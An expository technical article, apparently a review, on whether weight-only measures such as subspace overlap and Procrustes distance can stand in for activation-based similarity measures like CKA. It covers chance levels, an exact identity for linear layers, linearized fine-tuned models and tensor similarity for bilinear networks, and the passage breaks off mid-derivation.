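# Comparing neural networks by their weights alone: subspace angles and Procrustes distance as substitutes for activation similarity

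## Activations, weights and the measures used to compare them

A neural network is a sequence of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Training sets the adjustable numbers inside those layers, called weights. To find out whether two trained networks represent their inputs alike, researchers usually run both on the same data and compare the layers' outputs, called activations. Some researchers instead use a weight-only measure, which is a similarity score computed only from the trained weights.

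A person may have the weight files of two networks but lack the training data, a machine big enough to run the models, or a way to choose fair test inputs. If the weights alone could show whether the networks represent the world similarly, that person could still compare them, and the result would not depend on the choice of test inputs.

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, distinguish functional similarity, which concerns a network's outputs, from representational similarity, which concerns its intermediate layers. If two networks produce different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer explains the whole difference. Two networks with matching outputs can still have quite dissimilar representations. Weights are further removed from outputs than representations are, because a layer's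 response depends on both its weights and the data.

### What a layer reads and writes

The simplest layer multiplies an input vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give $y = Wx$. Most layers also add a constant and apply a simple nonlinear function. If the input has $m$ numbers and the layer has $p$ neurons, $W$ has $m$ columns and $p$ rows, each holding one neuron's incoming weights. The layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given input. The activations for $n$ inputs form a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron, which is the layer's representation of those inputs.

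The row space of $W$ consists of all linear combinations of its rows and lies in the input space. Any part of $x$ perpendicular to the row space has no effect on the output, so researchers say that the layer "reads" from its row space. The column space contains every output that $W$ can produce, and the layer "writes" to it. The singular value decomposition, $W = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, pairs input directions with output directions. The layer multiplies the component of $x$ along each right singular vector (a column of $V$) by a singular value and outputs the result along the matching left singular vector (a column of $U$).

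The row space of a full-rank square matrix, say 4,096 by 4,096, is the whole input space. Any two such matrices of the same size have the same row space, whatever the networks have learned. Useful comparisons therefore keep only the top $k$ singular vectors, or use matrices that are narrow by construction.

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, contain many narrow weight matrices. Their blocks communicate through the residual stream, a running vector that each block reads from and adds its output to. In the small version of GPT-2, this vector has 768 entries, while the weight matrices of each attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) are 64 wide. Each head therefore reads from and writes to 64-dimensional subspaces of the same 768-dimensional space. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection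 Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) interpret the overlap between two such subspaces as the amount of information the heads can share.

### The measures

Let $X$ and $Y$ be two representations of the same $n$ inputs, with the mean of each column subtracted. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks, is

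$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator of CKA equals the dot product of two $n \times n$ matrices, $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$, each of which lists how similar every pair of inputs is within one network. Comparing these matrices doesn't require matching neurons between the networks. Rotating a representation or scaling it uniformly doesn't change the score.

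The older canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the combinations of each network's neurons that correlate best and averages the correlations. Applying an invertible linear transformation to either network's activations doesn't change that average, so CCA ignores how much the activations vary along each direction. Kornblith and colleagues showed that linear CKA resembles CCA but weights each pair of directions by the variance they explain.

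The orthogonal Procrustes distance is what remains after one matrix has undergone the best possible rotation or reflection onto the other. For representations of equal width its square is

$$\min_{R^{\top}R=I}\|Y-XR\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\,\|Y^{\top}X\|_*,$$

where the nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. CKA's numerator sums the squares of those same singular values, so large shared directions dominate CKA more than they dominate Procrustes.

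Principal angles compare two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other; the next is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are orthonormal bases (perpendicular vectors of length one) for two $k$-dimensional subspaces, the singular values of $U^{\top}U'$ are the cosines of the principal angles. Subspace overlap is the mean squared cosine:

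$$\mathrm{overlap}(U,U')=\frac{1}{k}\|U^{\top}U'\|_F^2=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i.$$

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for orthogonal ones. If two subspaces each use 64 axes from a common set of perpendicular axes and share 32 of them, the overlap is 0.5.

Authors scale this quantity differently, so published numbers may not be directly comparable. Yamagiwa and colleagues report the sum without dividing by $k$. *Collaborative and Efficient Fine-tuning* (Magakyan, Reisizadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares the low-rank weight updates that fine-tuning produces for different tasks and reports the square root of the overlap, so an overlap of 0.25 appears as 0.5.

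Subspace overlap is also closer to CCA than to CKA. For two representations of equal width, the mean squared CCA correlation equals the overlap between the column spaces of the two activation matrices. Like CCA, the overlap of weight subspaces discards the singular values, and CCA's poor results in the tests below are a reason for some caution about discarding them.

### When the rows are neurons

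All these formulas can also be applied to weight matrices, but the scores then mean something different. In activation matrices, row 7 of $X$ and row 7 of $Y$ are responses to the same input, and the neurons are columns, whose order has no effect on CKA. In a weight matrix, row 7 holds the incoming weights of the seventh neuron, and it is paired with the seventh neuron of another network only because of its position in the file. Reordering one network's neurons therefore changes the score, even though such a reordering (with a matching change in the next layer) is a weight symmetry, meaning that it leaves the network's function unchanged. The rotations that leave CKA unchanged are now rotations of the layer's input space.

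Transposing both matrices makes the comparison independent of neuron order, but each input coordinate must then represent the same thing in both networks. This is plausible for models fine-tuned from the same starting weights. We have no reason to expect it of networks trained separately unless we first align them by finding which neurons or directions correspond.

Subtracting column means, a routine step, removes each neuron's average response when applied to activations, but when applied to weights it removes the pattern of incoming weights that all the neurons share. It is not obvious that this shared pattern should be removed.

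The largest change is that weight-only measures leave out the input covariance, which describes how the layer's inputs vary and correlate. The weight matrix alone doesn't show which inputs occur, so most of the variation in the data might lie along a direction with a small singular value. Under special conditions on the inputs, a formula relates the CKA of weights to the CKA of activations, but real inputs aren't guaranteed to meet those conditions.

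### Chance levels

Two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of an $m$-dimensional space have an expected overlap of exactly $k/m$, so even unrelated matrices have a nonzero expected score. The unnormalized overlap is the trace of $PP'$, where $P$ and $P'$ are the matrices that project onto the two subspaces. Because all directions are equally likely, each projection matrix has average $(k/m)I$. The expected trace is then $m(k/m)^2 = k^2/m$, and dividing by $k$ gives $k/m$. *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (2025) contains a proof along these lines, with simulations in 2,048 dimensions that match it closely.

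Ordinary CKA also has a chance level, which can be high. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random matrices. For two matrices with $n$ rows and $p$ columns each, it reduces to $p/(p+n+1)$. The table applies both formulas to sizes typical of transformers.

| Comparison of unrelated matrices | Chance level |
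|---|---|
| Subspace overlap, 16 directions in 4,096 | 0.004 |
| Subspace overlap, 64 directions in 768 | 0.083 |
| Subspace overlap, 2,048 directions in 4,096 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary linear CKA, 4,096 rows by 4,096 columns | 0.5 |
| Ordinary linear CKA, 16,384 rows by 4,096 columns | 0.2 |
| Ordinary linear CKA, 4,096 rows by 16,384 columns | 0.8 |

An overlap of 0.5 would be remarkable for 16 directions and means nothing for 2,048. The CKA rows matter especially for weights. Researchers comparing activations can often add inputs until $n$ is far larger than $p$, which drives the chance level down. The shape of a weight matrix is fixed, and merely transposing a rectangular one can move the chance level from 0.2 to 0.8. (Trained weights are not random noise, so these CKA figures are only a rough guide.)

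Almost any real structure also exceeds the random level by a factor of hundreds, so a comparison with other real structure is more informative. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space, where the overlap expected by chance is 0.00078. The subspaces associated with a model's "persona" in different subject areas had a mean overlap of 0.513, about 657 times chance. But the subspaces for writing style reached 0.801 and those for topic 0.455.

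Murphy and colleagues recommend a debiased version of CKA, which removes the inflation and can range from −1 to 1. They demonstrated it on brain recordings of people looking at images. With magnetoencephalography data, ordinary CKA between the recordings and an image network stayed just as high after they shuffled the recordings so that brain responses no longer matched the images. Debiased CKA correctly fell to zero on the shuffled data. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding random noise to language-model representations raised their ordinary CKA.

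Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two sources of inflated similarity scores that can mislead research on the hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that networks converge on a common representation as they grow, even across vision and language. First, chance similarity rises with a layer's width relative to the number of inputs. Second, researchers commonly report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score.

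Their remedy is to shuffle the correspondence between inputs many times, recompute the reported statistic each time (including the search for the best layer pair), and find the threshold $\tau$ that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is then

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

for a measure whose maximum is 1. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For Procrustes distance it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. A measure that only asks whether the two networks agree on each input's nearest neighbors stayed near 0.85.

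That contrast may have another explanation. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that CKA can be low when one network stretches the distances between inputs relative to the other, even if both networks rank all those distances in the same order and so agree on every neighbor. It adds that the gap between the calibrated trends may depend partly on taking the best layer. Calibration is still justified, but it is less certain that large-scale geometry fails to converge.

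The shuffling procedure only partly carries over to weights. Permuting the rows of a weight matrix tests whether matching neurons by position beats matching them at random. This test makes sense for two models that started from the same weights, but the original pairing is already arbitrary for separately trained networks, so a null result would not be evidence of anything about what they have learned.

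### How researchers tested the activation measures

Researchers trust activation measures to the extent that they have passed tests with a known answer. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starting points. For each layer of one copy, they checked which layer of another copy a measure scored as most similar, which should be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, 11.1% for a weighted form of CCA called PWCCA, and 1.4% for the mean CCA correlation. The gap was much narrower for transformers, where every measure achieved non-trivial accuracy.

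They also proved that CCA, like any measure that invertible linear transformations leave unchanged, must give the same score to every full-rank representation once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. The same problem arises with square weight matrices.

A measure's ability to find the right layer is weak evidence that it detects differences in behavior. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed that a measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) but not to changes that don't (specificity). PWCCA performed poorly on specificity. They compared two copies of the language model BERT that differed only in random seed, and PWCCA placed the two seventh layers further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own network.

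To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. They recorded when each measure's distance between the damaged and intact representations exceeded its usual distance between two random seeds. They also tracked how accurately a simple classifier could identify a sentence's sentiment from the layer. Accuracy started at 80%, and guessing would give 50%. The last column of the table shows the average rank correlation between each measure and differences in performance across their wider language benchmarks.

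| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy by then | Average rank correlation, language |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% | 0.544 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% | 0.580 |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% | 0.557 |

CKA detected the damage only after most of the useful information was gone. Ding and colleagues attribute this to CKA's dependence on the largest singular values. Procrustes was the most consistent of the three measures, though its lead in the last column is small. All three nearly failed on a harder set of BERT models, which differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds and were scored on unusual test sentences. On sentences involving numerical reasoning, no rank correlation exceeded 0.122.

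*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of similarity measures so far, with six tests, 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets. Two of the tests check whether a measure tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three use groups of models deliberately trained in different ways, such as with randomized labels, a shortcut that leaked the answer, or altered inputs. Models within a group should score as more similar than models from different groups. The remaining test checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart.

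No measure was best for every type of network. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. Even within the language tests, it scored only 0.38 on one dataset, where 1 is perfect separation, at distinguishing BERT models that had relied on different shortcuts. It scored 1.00 on the same test for an image network.

Each of the 24 measures in ReSi takes two activation matrices for the same inputs and returns a number. Ding and colleagues also tested only activation measures in 2021, so neither study provides evidence for or against comparing weights.

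### CKA as an imperfect yardstick

Most studies of weight similarity would use CKA as the benchmark, so its defects matter. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved that moving part of a dataset far enough in one direction can drive linear CKA close to zero. If a fraction $\rho$ of the points stays put, the limit is proportional to $\rho/(1-\rho)$. A single outlier among tens of thousands of points can be enough if it is far enough away. In an image network, they shifted one class of images while keeping the classes separable. CKA fell towards 0, although one linear classifier still labeled both the original and shifted versions with more than 90% accuracy.

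Davari and colleagues then trained a network to change its CKA scores while keeping its outputs. Its accuracy was 85.9% at first and about 85.5% after they pushed the similarity between all layers as high or as low as possible. They also produced networks whose layer-by-layer CKA charts formed pictures of a Christmas tree and a goblin, with almost no loss of accuracy. Nobody trains networks this way in practice, and they say they do not mean to discredit work that uses CKA. Still, the score is evidently only loosely related to the function a network computes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that there are pairs of networks that compute the same function while their linear CKA tends to zero.

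Davari and colleagues also compared a normally trained image network with one trained to memorize random labels and an untrained one. The early layers had high CKA across all three networks, but the filters in those layers, which are the weights, looked drastically different. A weight-only measure that scored those layers as dissimilar would contradict CKA but arguably be correct.

### What a weight-only measure would have to show

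The most basic requirement for a weight-based measure is that it agree with activation similarity over many pairs of networks, from near-identical to unrelated. The matrices compared should have the same shape, or the scores should be corrected for shape. Chance levels for both kinds of measure depend on layer size, so a study that mixed large and small layers could find a strong correlation that came from the sizes alone. Measuring activation similarity with debiased or calibrated CKA and at least one other measure, such as Procrustes, would guard against favoring a weight-based measure that merely reproduces CKA's peculiarities.

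Even if a weight-only measure agreed with activation similarity, that would not test whether it also reflects how the networks behave. ReSi's design could be reused with little change, because its trained models are public and a weight-only measure could score the same pairs. The comparison would not require assuming that CKA is correct, since the experimenters chose how the groups of models differ.

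When a weight-based score correlates with activation similarity, shared starting weights are the hardest explanation to rule out. Two models fine-tuned from the same starting weights will usually have similar weights and similar activations, so a score that detected only their shared origin would still correlate with activation similarity across any collection of related and unrelated models. Testing whether a score measures more than shared origin requires pairs of related models whose representations have diverged during training, and pairs of unrelated models whose representations have become similar. A measure of representation should give the unrelated pairs the higher score.

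## When weights alone determine how similar the activations are

For layers that only multiply their input by a matrix, a short calculation gives the exact relation between weight similarity and activation similarity. The two agree if the inputs vary equally in every direction, but otherwise they can disagree almost completely. Exact results also exist for models that stay close to common starting weights and for networks built from multiplications, but both use a different notion of similarity from CKA.

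### The identity for linear layers

Suppose two layers with weight matrices $A$ and $B$ receive the same $n$ inputs. Let the rows of $Z$ be those inputs, with the mean of each column subtracted, and let $S=Z^{\top}Z/n$ be the input covariance. The layers' activations are $X=ZA^{\top}$ and $Y=ZB^{\top}$. (Any constant that a layer adds disappears when CKA subtracts the means.) The products in the CKA formula become

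$$Y^{\top}X=n\,BSA^{\top},\qquad X^{\top}X=n\,ASA^{\top},\qquad Y^{\top}Y=n\,BSB^{\top}.$$

The factors of $n$ cancel, and transposing a matrix doesn't change its Frobenius norm, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|ASB^{\top}\|_F^2}{\|ASA^{\top}\|_F\,\|BSB^{\top}\|_F}.$$

*The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves the first half of this step, that the CKA between any two representations is the squared norm of their cross-covariance divided by the product of the norms of their own covariances. Because the layers here are linear, each covariance is a product of weight matrices and $S$.

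If the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the inputs are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction. $S$ is then a multiple of the identity matrix, the variance cancels, and only weights remain:

$$\frac{\|AB^{\top}\|_F^2}{\|AA^{\top}\|_F\,\|BB^{\top}\|_F}=\frac{\langle A^{\top}A,\,B^{\top}B\rangle}{\|A^{\top}A\|_F\,\|B^{\top}B\|_F}.$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and summing the results, so the right-hand side is the cosine between $A^{\top}A$ and $B^{\top}B$, treated as two long vectors. We call this cosine the weight score. It equals the CKA of the transposed weight matrices, computed without subtracting the column means, so neuron order doesn't affect it. Applying any rotation $R$ to the layer's outputs doesn't affect it either, because $(RA)^{\top}(RA)=A^{\top}A$.

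The two scores agree for every pair of layers only if the inputs are isotropic. Two single neurons that read perpendicular directions have a weight score of 0, so the scores agree only if the neurons' outputs are uncorrelated. This holds for every choice of perpendicular directions only if $S$ is a multiple of the identity. For a particular pair of layers, the inputs only have to be isotropic within the directions that at least one of the two layers reads.

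The same substitution works for the orthogonal Procrustes distance between layers with equal numbers of neurons. Per input, the squared distance between the activations is

$$\operatorname{tr}(ASA^{\top})+\operatorname{tr}(BSB^{\top})-2\,\|ASB^{\top}\|_*,$$

and with $S=I$ it becomes the squared Procrustes distance between the weight matrices, with the rotation acting on the neurons. Subspace overlap needs a further assumption. If all the nonzero singular values of $A$ are equal, $A^{\top}A$ is a multiple of the projection onto the layer's row space. If the same is true of $B$, and both layers read $k$ dimensions, the weight score is exactly the overlap of the two row spaces. Overlap therefore equals activation CKA only if the inputs are isotropic and each layer also amplifies everything it reads by the same amount.

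All of this assumes that both layers receive the same inputs. That is true for the first layers of two networks run on the same data, but deeper layers receive the outputs of earlier layers, which can differ between the networks. When the inputs differ, the numerator of CKA becomes $\|ACB^{\top}\|_F^2$, where $C$ is the covariance between the two layers' inputs. If each layer's own inputs are isotropic, and matching coordinates have a correlation of $c$ while all others have none, CKA is $c^2$ times the weight score. Two layers with identical weights and a $c$ of 0.7 would then have a CKA of 0.49.

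### Two examples of disagreement

Take two layers with one neuron each and two inputs. CKA between single neurons is just the squared correlation of their outputs.

In the first example, $A=[1,0]$ and $B=[0,1]$, so one neuron copies the first input and the other copies the second. The weight score is 0 because $AB^{\top}=0$. But if both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, then $ASB^{\top}=0.9$, the denominator is 1, and activation CKA is $0.9^2=0.81$.

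In the second, $A=[1,\,0.1]$ and $B=[1,\,-0.1]$. Here $AB^{\top}=0.99$ and $AA^{\top}=BB^{\top}=1.01$, so the weight score is $0.99^2/1.01^2\approx0.96$. The outputs are $x_1+0.1x_2$ and $x_1-0.1x_2$. If the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 100, then $x_1$ and $0.1x_2$ both have variance 1. Their sum and difference are therefore uncorrelated, and CKA is 0.

Procrustes distance fails in the same way. The table shows the squared distance divided by its largest possible value for matrices of that size, so 0 means a perfect fit.

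| Example | Weight score | Activation CKA | Procrustes, weights | Procrustes, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different weights, correlated inputs | 0 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Similar weights, unequal input variances | 0.96 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The first failure means that when several input directions carry nearly the same signal, training may settle on one of them in one network and on another in the next. The two layers then pick up nearly the same information, but the weight score counts them as different. The second failure means that two layers can agree on all their large weights and still respond differently, because a small weight multiplied by a very large input may determine most of the output.

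*Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026), which proposes merging similar layers of a language model to save memory, describes CKA as measuring functional equivalence rather than similarity of weights. Layers with different weights will have a high CKA if they transform the data similarly, but layers with similar weights may not have a high CKA if they operate on different inputs. The effect of different inputs is the problem of the covariance $C$ above. The second example is slightly different, because both neurons received the same inputs.

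Rescaling the weights fixes both examples. For linear layers, activation CKA always equals the weight score of the rescaled matrices $AS^{1/2}$ and $BS^{1/2}$, where $S^{1/2}$ is the symmetric square root of the input covariance $S$. In the second example, the rescaled weights are $[1,1]$ and $[1,-1]$, which are perpendicular, as they should be for uncorrelated outputs. This score uses the covariance as well as the weights, but it needs much less than the full data because $S$ has only one row and one column per input coordinate. For a square layer, $S$ is the same size as the weight matrix, so a developer could publish the two together.

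### How far real inputs are from isotropic

The number of directions that account for most of the variance in a model's activations differs greatly between models. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, ran 21 language models on the same sentences in ten languages. At the layer where each model's languages seemed to share the most, they counted how many principal components (perpendicular directions, in decreasing order of variance) account for 98% of the variance of the hidden states. Two were enough for Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, although these models have thousands of dimensions. The count was 1,702 for XGLM-4.5B and 3,477 for OPT-6.7B.

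Outlier activations explain some of this. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports single activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest values in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B reach only 30 to 40. In the models with very large activations, one or two components account for 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers. The other models need hundreds of components at every depth.

Most current transformers normalize the residual stream before the next weight matrix, so hidden states are not exactly what that matrix receives. *QuIP* (2023), a method for storing weights in very few bits, comes closer to the quantity in the identity. It uses the matrix of average products of every pair of a layer's inputs, which is $S$ without the subtraction of means. Across all layers of OPT models from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, the vast majority of these matrices had fewer than a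 quarter of their eigenvalues above 1% of the largest, whereas isotropic inputs would have equal eigenvalues. A nonzero mean can inflate the largest eigenvalue, so the covariance itself may be somewhat less lopsided.

The weights also give little hint of how lopsided their inputs are. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) examines the matrix each attention head uses to score pairs of tokens. In the three models with heads 128 wide, capturing a fixed share of the variance took 66 to 75 components for this matrix, but only 10 or 11 for the scores the same heads produced on real text. In GPT-2, the matrix needed about 25 times as many components as the scores.

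Engineers who compress language models face the same problem. *CARE* (2026) shows that replacing a weight matrix $W$ with an approximation $\widehat{W}$ causes an average squared output error of $\|\sqrt{C}\,(W-\widehat{W})\|_F^2$, where $C$ is the covariance of the layer's inputs, so this is the distance version of the CKA identity. *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) describes a standard remedy, multiplying the weights by a square root of the inputs' second-moment matrix before taking the singular value decomposition. Each singular value then equals the output error from dropping its component.

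The difference in practice is large. *Swift-SVD* (2026) compared methods of compressing the language model Qwen-32B. The compressed model averaged 0.59 on seven tasks when the method took account of activations. A plain decomposition of the weights at the same compression setting averaged 0.33, and its errors in predicting text were too large to be worth reporting. These experiments tested compression rather than similarity scores, but they suggest that the second example is relevant to real models, since a compressed matrix whose weights were as close as possible to the original's behaved very differently on data.

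Similarity researchers have begun to make the same correction. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) break a small language model's weight matrices into simple parts. They compare parts of the attention layers using the cosine between matrices of the form $W^{\top}W$, which is the weight score. They calculate that random matrices of the same shape would score 0.1427. The approximation for the chance level of CKA, $p/(p+n+1)$, gives the same figure for 128 neurons reading 768 inputs. They also use a data-weighted version of the score, because the residual stream is far from isotropic. Yamagiwa and colleagues similarly note that the squared Frobenius norm of a weight matrix is the average squared size of its output if the inputs are isotropic, which real activations need not be.

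When the two scores disagree, though, CKA isn't necessarily better. Suppose that nearly all the variation in the inputs lies along a single direction $v$. Every neuron's output is then roughly a multiple of the same signal, and CKA is close to 1 for any two layers that respond to $v$ at all, regardless of how else their weights differ. Qwen3-8B approaches this situation. At the layers where Holmström and colleagues found this concentration of variance, a simple classifier could not identify a token's language from the top components, but it was right 96–99% of the time using the remaining directions, which held at most 2% of the variance. Two layers could treat those remaining directions in opposite ways with almost no effect on CKA.

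Low-variance directions may often carry meaningful information. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) examines the directions that represent particular concepts in 17 language models. In the embedding layer, these directions did not clearly lean towards high or low variance, but from the first transformer layer onwards they leaned towards low variance. Random directions can do the same when a few components dominate, so the result is informative only to the extent that concept directions lean further than random ones. A weight score gives low-variance directions as much influence as any others, which makes it a poor predictor of CKA in such models. It may be a better guide than CKA to some of what the models compute, but this is a conjecture.

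### What the nonlinearity adds

The identity holds exactly for the direct output of a matrix multiplication, such as a transformer's queries, keys and values. Most layers then apply a nonlinear function, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The identity generally fails after this step.

The single-input, one-neuron layers $A=[1]$ and $B=[-1]$ have a weight score of 1. Their linear outputs also have a CKA of 1, because one is the negative of the other. After ReLU, the first neuron responds only to positive inputs and the second only to negative ones. For normally distributed inputs with mean zero, the correlation between them is about −0.47, and CKA falls to 0.22. Rotating or reflecting a linear layer's outputs doesn't change CKA, but ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so CKA after ReLU also depends on the individual neurons' directions.

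Biases also matter, even though they drop out of the linear identity. A large negative bias can keep a ReLU neuron at zero for every input, so two layers with identical weight matrices could have quite different sets of active neurons.

None of this makes a weight-only formula impossible for a single layer. If the inputs are isotropic and normally distributed, and two ReLU neurons have weight vectors of length 1 at an angle $\theta$ with no added constants, the average product of their outputs is

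$$\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{2\pi}.$$

Subtracting the product of their means, $1/(2\pi)$, gives the covariance. CKA after the ReLU can then be computed from the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors and the angles between them, though the formula differs from that of the weight score. The next layer is harder to analyze because its inputs are usually not isotropic. Even a linear layer turns isotropic inputs into outputs with covariance proportional to $AA^{\top}$, which is isotropic only if the layer's neurons have perpendicular weight vectors of equal length. ReLU outputs are also not normally distributed, so the formula above doesn't apply to the layer that receives them.

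### Models linearized around common starting weights

For models fine-tuned from the same starting weights $\theta_0$, there is an exact result that covers the whole network, nonlinearities included. It applies if the weights move so little that the output changes in proportion to the weight update:

$$f_{\theta}(x)=f_{\theta_0}(x)+\phi(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the gradient at the starting weights, which lists how sensitive the output for input $x$ is to each weight. A model that satisfies this equation exactly is called a linearized model. It is linear in its weights but can be as nonlinear in its input as any network.

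Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, argue from large collections of trained models that networks of the same architecture share a small set of weight directions. The October 2026 version of the paper includes a proposition about linearized models which implies that, for two models with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$,

$$\|f_{\theta_1}-f_{\theta_2}\|_{\mathcal H}=\|P_V(\theta_1-\theta_2)\|.$$

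$V$ is the space of all linear combinations of the gradients $\phi(x)$ over every possible input, and $P_V$ removes the part of the weight difference outside it. That part does not affect the output for any input. Gradient descent without weight decay (which shrinks all weights a little at each step) only adds multiples of gradients to the starting weights, so the update stays within $V$ and $P_V$ removes nothing. The distance between two weight updates is then exactly the distance between the two functions.

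The norm on the left comes from the tangent kernel, $K(x,x')=\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. The norm of a change in the function is the length of the shortest weight update that would produce it, which makes the result less surprising. Computing the norm requires no data because it doesn't depend on how often each input occurs.

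For the same reason, the norm does not measure the same thing as CKA. The simplest linearized model is $f(x)=w\cdot x$, whose gradient with respect to $w$ is $x$ and whose norm is the length of $w$. The two neurons in the second example above each have a norm of about 1 and are only 0.2 apart, but their outputs are uncorrelated. The neurons in the first example are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, the distance between perpendicular unit vectors, but their outputs have a correlation of 0.9.

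For an input $x$, the outputs of two linearized models differ by at most the distance between the models times the length of $\phi(x)$. In the second example, $\phi(x)$ typically has length 10, so the bound allows a difference of 2 between outputs whose standard deviation is only 1.4. The bound is useful if the gradients are small. A large distance does not guarantee that the outputs differ much, since a long weight update may change the function mainly on inputs that never occur.

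Unlike CKA, the norm measures the network's final output rather than the representation at some layer, and it includes only what fine-tuning changed. Both models' outputs also contain the shared part $f_{\theta_0}$, which can keep CKA near 1 even if fine-tuning pushed the models in opposite directions. *The Geometry of Updates* proves a similar separation for the output layer, where two tasks can have identical representations, and so a CKA of 1, while the paper's measure of how well their updates align is 0. The alignment of updates can't be calculated from CKA alone.

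The proposition extends from pairs to collections of models. In the tangent-kernel norm, the covariance of the functions has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the covariance of the weights (after applying $P_V$, if needed), and the leading directions correspond. Principal component analysis of the weights is therefore equivalent to principal component analysis of the functions in that norm.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to real fine-tuning. Kaushik and colleagues call the linearized setting idealized and use it to motivate their method, not to prove that it works. They say that their procedure departs from this setting by decomposing each dimension of the weight arrays separately and by subtracting a different kind of mean. They also say that several of their collections contain models trained from scratch, which have no common $\theta_0$. AdamW, the usual optimizer for transformers,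 also breaks the condition that removes $P_V$, because its weight decay and its separate rescaling of the gradient for each weight can each take the update outside $V$. The distance between the raw updates would then be only an upper bound on the distance between the functions.

### Tensor similarity for networks built from multiplications

It is also possible to change the network so that the algebra works. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, start from the bilinear layer, which applies two weight matrices to the same input and multiplies the results neuron by neuron:

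$$f(x)=D\big((L\tilde{x})\odot(R\tilde{x})\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries, $\tilde{x}$ is the input with an extra coordinate fixed at 1, and $D$ mixes the products into outputs. There is no other nonlinearity. Each output is a quadratic polynomial, a weighted sum of products of two input coordinates, and the weights of that sum form a three-dimensional array, or tensor:

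$$T_{ijk}=\sum_h D_{ih}L_{hj}R_{hk}.$$

Reordering the hidden neurons only reorders the terms of the sum, and doubling a row of $L$ while halving the matching column of $D$ leaves the sum unchanged. Comparing tensors instead of the separate matrices therefore removes both symmetries.

Swapping $L$ and $R$ can still change the tensor without changing the function. For example, a neuron with $L=[1,0]$ and $R=[0,1]$ multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$. The swap leaves this product unchanged but moves the tensor's single nonzero entry, so the cosine between the original and swapped tensors is 0. Since $x_jx_k = x_kx_j$, only the average of $T_{ijk}$ and $T_{ikj}$ affects the output. Symmetrization replaces both entries with that average, which makes the two tensors identical and raises their cosine to 1.

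In its simplest form, tensor similarity is the cosine between the symmetrized tensors, and it ranges from −1 to 1. For a single layer, the score is 1 if and only if one function is a positive multiple of the other, which none of the measures discussed so far can guarantee. This holds because every polynomial of a given degree corresponds to exactly one symmetric tensor, so equal functions have equal tensors, and because a cosine equals 1 only if one vector is a positive multiple of the other.

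The version that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues recommend goes a step further and matches how well the outputs agree on average. For a layer with one output and symmetrized weights $T$ and $T'$, and for isotropic, normally distributed inputs,

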